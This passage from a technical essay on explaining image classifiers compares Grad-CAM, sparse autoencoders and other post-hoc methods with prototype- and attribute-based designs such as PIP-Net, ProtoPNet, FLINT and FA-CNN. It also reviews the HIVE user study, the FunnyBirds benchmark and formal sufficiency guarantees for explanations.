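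In other networks, α_dk describes only the effect of small changes. If a class score rises with a filter's response until the response reaches 1 and then levels off, the gradient at a response of 2 is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the filter no weight even if the filter supplied the whole score. Max pooling can cause the opposite error. If a PIP-Net prototype for white wing bars responds at two positions, only the stronger response counts towards the class score, but Grad-CAM applied to the prototype's map would highlight both.

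Grad-CAM's main advantage is that it does not require changing the classifier. Replacing VGG-16's final layers, as CAM requires, raised its classification error on ImageNet from 30.4% to 33.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the original network and used maps from both methods to draw boxes around objects. Grad-CAM's localization error was 56.5% with one guess allowed, compared with 57.2% for CAM, but CAM did slightly better with five.

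### What attribute designs add to the sum

ResNet-50's class scores are sums of filter contributions, so listing those contributions explains its last step exactly, without any change to the network. "Filter 1,204 contributed 0.7" describes that calculation as faithfully as "orange beak contributed 0.7" describes the one in Comprehensible CNN.

Attribute designs are meant to give each term in the sum a meaning, and some also reduce the number of terms, but they don't make the sum more exact. In that one respect, an ordinary ResNet-50 is more transparent than Interpretable CNN, whose fully connected layers mix the filters' outputs.

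The layers below the filters are equally opaque in both kinds of network, and if a filter is misnamed, the explanation is false even if the arithmetic is exact. An intrinsically interpretable model can therefore mislead people in much the same way as the imitation that attributed predictions to race, because its explanation can include evidence that the model did not use.

### Finding attributes in a finished network

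If an ordinary network's main shortcoming is a lack of meaningful terms, researchers can look for them without retraining it. One method, non-negative matrix factorisation, starts with a table of responses, with one row per image position and one column per filter. It approximates each row as a weighted sum of a few recurring patterns, with no negative weights.

Suppose three filters respond to a striped coat with 2, 1 and 0, and to hooves with 0, 1 and 1. At a position that shows both, they respond with 2, 2 and 1. The second filter is polysemantic because it responds to both patterns, but the factorisation can still separate them. If the class weights for zebra are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, one unit of the stripe pattern adds 2 · 0.5 + 1 · 1 = 2.0 to the zebra score, and one unit of the hoof pattern adds 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. These are the weights in the zebra table at the start, although no single filter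 in this network stands for stripes or hooves.

Real responses don't fit a few patterns perfectly, so part of each class score remains unexplained. Someone also has to choose the number of patterns and name them, with the same risk of error as for filters.

Another option is to keep the filters but use fewer of them to compute each class score. In 2021, Wong and colleagues did this by fitting a new linear layer with few nonzero weights to the frozen features of a trained network. The result is only partly a post-hoc explanation, because the new layer can make different predictions from the old one. The filters also don't change, so any that responded to several attributes still do. The SLDD-Model starts with the same kind of layer, but its accuracy on ImageNet was poor before the backbone was retrained too.

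A sparse autoencoder looks for many more patterns than there are filters but allows only a few to be active at once. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a ConvNeXt that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last feature maps have 768 channels and 49 positions, so each photograph supplies 49 lists of 768 numbers. The autoencoder turns each list x into 8,192 features z and then tries to rebuild the list:

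z = max(0, W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Its loss is the average squared difference between the original list x and the rebuilt list x̂, plus 0.01 times the average size of the features. The second term pushes most features to zero. The rebuilt lists preserved 99.8% of the variance in the originals.

Sharma looked at the 50 patches that activated each feature most strongly and chose eight features that looked interpretable. One responded mostly to the struts between a biplane's wings and another mostly to the windows of airliners, but none of the eight responded to only one part. For three of them, all 50 patches came from one family of aircraft, so these features may identify a class rather than an attribute that several classes share.

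To test whether the features mattered, Sharma blurred the area around each feature's strongest response. This changed the prediction in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area of similar size. It also lowered the correct class's score by 4.5 points on average. Setting the feature to zero at all 49 positions lowered the score by only 0.1 points and never changed the prediction.

The features therefore located important regions, but blurring a region removes all the evidence in it, and most of that evidence evidently reached the class score through other features. Attribute designs can also spread evidence across many features, as with the 43 PIP-Net prototypes that responded to coloured patches in skin photographs.

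### FLINT and FA-CNN

Some models don't clearly belong to either category. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) describes FLINT, which consists of two connected networks, a predictor and an interpreter. The predictor is an ordinary classifier. The interpreter passes the outputs of some of the predictor's hidden layers through a small network to produce non-negative attribute responses, then feeds these to a linear layer that is trained to reproduce the predictor's output.

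FLINT divides each attribute's contribution by the largest absolute contribution, so contributions of 3.0, 1.5 and −0.6 become relevance scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.2. The explanation lists the attributes that score above a chosen threshold. Unlike the softmax in Comprehensible CNN, this division preserves the contributions' ratios and signs.

Three kinds of loss shape the interpreter:

- Its output should match the predictor's.
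- A further network should be able to redraw the image from the attribute responses, which encourages the attributes to describe what is in the picture.
- Few attributes should be active for any one image, but many should be active across a batch. This discourages the interpreter from simply learning one attribute per class.

In FLINT, Parekh and colleagues can train the interpreter together with the predictor or add it to a finished one. The second option is clearly a post-hoc method. Joint training can make the predictor's hidden layers easier to interpret, but the predictor still makes the decision, and the contributions add up exactly only to the interpreter's output. Rudin's objection to imitations therefore applies in both cases, though less strongly than usual, because the interpreter works from the predictor's own hidden layers. Parekh and colleagues treat disagreement between the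 two networks as a possible reason to doubt the prediction.

Farvardin and Chapman (2026, *End-to-end Feature Alignment*) designed a network, FA-CNN, whose raw feature maps are already Grad-CAM maps. It reserves an equal number of its last filters for each class. A class's score before normalisation is the average response of its filters over all positions, with no learned class weights. The gradient of that score is therefore the same for every response in the class's own maps and zero for all other responses. Grad-CAM's formula then reduces to the average of the class's maps, up to a constant factor that doesn't affect the heat map.

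FA-CNN also makes the layers below somewhat easier to follow. Layer L combines its input with new results in fixed proportions:

X_L = max(0, (1 − 1/L) · X_(L−1) + (1/L) · tanh(F(X_(L−1))))

F stands for the layer's convolutions, and tanh keeps their results between −1 and 1. Farvardin and Chapman prove that, after rescaling, no value in a feature map can change by more than 1/N from one layer to the next in a network of N layers. With 20 layers, the limit is 0.05, so the maps change gradually. For a photograph of a stork, the early maps responded to the grass in the background, and the later maps suppressed it.

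This shows when the network settles on the stork but not which features of the stork it uses. Each FA-CNN filter belongs to one class, so no filter represents an attribute shared across classes, such as "red leg". FA-CNN's built-in maps contain the same information as Grad-CAM's, so a design can be intrinsically interpretable without explaining more than a post-hoc method would.

### Explanations that convince people

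In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of explanation with 950 online participants in 19 studies. They tested Grad-CAM and three intrinsically interpretable models: ProtoPNet, BagNet and ProtoTree. BagNet scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, and ProtoTree is a decision tree that checks for one prototype at each branch.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the correct class, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the class names to keep people from relying on what they already knew. The results for CUB were:

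| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct predictions | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted wrong predictions | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the right class when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Chose the right class when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet and BagNet helped them somewhat to tell wrong predictions from correct ones, while Grad-CAM made little difference. In the distinction task, Grad-CAM did best when the model was right but was close to chance when the model was wrong. Neither kind of explanation was clearly better overall.

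The study conditions also differed between methods. Each method had its own display, and Kim and colleagues considerably simplified the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Participants in the ProtoTree study made the tree's last two decisions themselves. Each study had only 50 participants, whose individual results varied widely, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

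Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings barely correlated with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06), and Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. This supports Hoffmann and colleagues' concern that a network may match patches for different reasons than a person would.

Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. Most attribute designs lose less accuracy than that, but the same participants often failed to spot wrong predictions, so their preference is weak evidence that the explanations are worth the lost accuracy.

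*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's treatment of prototype models. It objects that people give unreliable answers when rating vague qualities on a fine scale. It also notes that HIVE sorted the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, whereas many of these models use the values of all prototypes together. Participants may therefore have judged a different explanation from the one the model provides.

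### Removing parts from artificial birds

People can't see whether an explanation correctly describes a network's internal calculation, so *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests explanations without human judges. It uses 50,500 rendered pictures of 50 invented bird species, and each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A program can redraw a bird without its beak, and the drop in the class score shows how much the beak mattered. Half of the training pictures had parts removed at random, so a picture of a bird without a beak resembles pictures the networks were trained on.

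They scored each explanation from 0 to 1 on three properties. Completeness is high when the parts marked as important are enough to preserve the prediction, removing them changes it, and the explanation doesn't mark irrelevant parts. Correctness compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with the actual drops in the class score. Contrastivity measures whether explanations for two different classes point to the parts that belong to each. Selected results were:

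| Explanation | Backbone | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| BagNet | own design | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Integrated Gradients is a post-hoc method that sums gradients as the picture changes gradually from a blank image to the original. BagNet had the best mean score of all 24 combinations in the study, and ProtoPNet had the worst among those scored on all three properties. Both are intrinsically interpretable, so that label alone is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate.

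ProtoPNet's correctness score of 0.24 means that the parts its explanation ranked highest tended to matter least. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation, so 0.5 means no relationship and 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of −0.52. Some of this negative correlation may come from the way Hesse and colleagues turned ProtoPNet's prototype boxes into scores for parts, and they warn that comparisons between different types of explanation need caution.

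Of 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched with prototypes, only 510 touched a body part that the prototype also contained. About a quarter (26.3%) touched no part of the bird that distinguishes species, and 18.5% contained four or five parts.

Grad-CAM did much better on VGG-16, where its weights are approximations, than on ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50's class score splits exactly into contributions. One likely reason is that VGG-16's last maps have four times as many positions. Another is that each position in ResNet-50's last maps can depend on the whole picture. Removing the beak can therefore change responses at the tail, and an exact split of the final sum doesn't show this. BagNet limits each response to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, which may explain its high score.

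Neither HIVE nor FunnyBirds included PIP-Net, Comprehensible CNN or any model from the QPM family. ProtoPNet's poor results show that designers need to test a built-in explanation rather than assume it is accurate. They are not direct evidence against these other models, because PIP-Net was designed to correct some of ProtoPNet's faults.

### Do the displayed prototypes settle the prediction?

As the PIP-Net example showed, the contributions an explanation displays may not be enough to determine the prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) introduced a way to check whether they are. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about a network's internal responses that guarantees its prediction, so any image for which those facts hold gets the same class. The set is minimal if removing any fact breaks the guarantee.

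Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, apply the idea to ordinary networks with a linear last layer. Let c be the predicted class, k a rival, and S the set of filters whose responses the explanation states. If all responses lie between 0 and 1, the smallest possible lead of c over k is

lead_k(S) = Σ_(d in S) p_d · (w_dc − w_dk) + Σ_(d not in S) min(0, w_dc − w_dk)

plus the difference between the two classes' constants. The second sum assumes the worst about every filter that the explanation omits. If the lead is positive for every rival, the stated responses guarantee the prediction.

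In the zebra example, the stripes have a weight of 2.0 for both zebra and tiger, while the hooves have a weight of 1.5 for zebra and 0 for tiger. A response of 0.8 for hooves therefore guarantees that zebra leads tiger by 1.2, whatever the response for stripes. This makes the hooves a complete explanation on their own, although the stripes contributed more to the zebra score. If the model also has a class "horse" with weights of 0 for stripes and 1.5 for hooves, the explanation has to include both attributes.

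The guarantee depends on the upper limit for the responses. Suppose there is also a filter for orange coats, with a weight of 1 for tiger and 0 for zebra, and its response to this photograph is zero. If the explanation omits this filter, the tiger score could rise by at most 1, which would still leave zebra ahead by 0.2. Without an upper limit, the tiger score could rise by any amount, so the explanation would have to include the absence of an orange coat.

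ResNet-50's responses have no upper limit. Hoarau and colleagues suggest adding a function that keeps them between 0 and 1, which may reduce accuracy, or estimating a limit from data, which gives only a statistical guarantee. PIP-Net needs neither because its softmax already limits presence scores to 1. One photograph can have several minimal explanations, and the one that Hoarau and colleagues' algorithm finds depends on the order in which it tries to remove filters.

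For prototype models, Soria and colleagues tested lists of the strongest prototypes. No prototype left off such a list can respond more strongly than the last one on it. Suppose three listed prototypes give the predicted class 5, 4 and 3 points, and a rival class has ten unlisted prototypes with weights of 1. Each of the ten could respond with up to 3, giving the rival up to 30 points against 12. If none of the rival's prototypes appear further down, the list has to continue until the responses fall below 1.2 to rule out the rival.

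This explains why ProtoPNet needed an average of 314 prototypes to guarantee a prediction on CUB, although its usual display shows about ten. ProtoPool needed 67, TesNet (a relative of ProtoPNet that compares directions instead of distances) needed 58, and PIP-Net needed 18.

PIP-Net's short lists depended on the ranking. Soria and colleagues also tried a method that starts with every prototype with a nonzero weight for the predicted class, then adds those that could help a rival most. On CUB, this method needed more prototypes than the ranked list did, over 200 or about 28% of PIP-Net's total. On photographs of cats and dogs, it needed 30, while the ranked list needed 131. The length of a sufficient explanation therefore depends on both the model and the kind of facts the explanation contains.

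All these numbers are calculated for worst cases that may never occur. The calculation includes cases where a rival class's ten prototypes activate together, even if no real bird could activate them all. A person who knows what birds look like could probably be confident of the prediction with fewer prototypes, though without a guarantee.

*No silver bullet* extends the argument to models that people usually consider readable, such as decision trees. A person can often find a correct explanation by following the tree, but it may include many conditions that don't affect the outcome, which a separate calculation can remove. By this reasoning, an intrinsically interpretable model doesn't make post-hoc analysis unnecessary, although it can make the analysis much easier.

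*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* claims that its guarantees make misleading explanations impossible, because no input that matches the explanation could get a different class. The guarantees cover the class but not the names or pictures attached to the prototypes, so an explanation can guarantee the prediction and still mislead by giving a prototype the wrong name.
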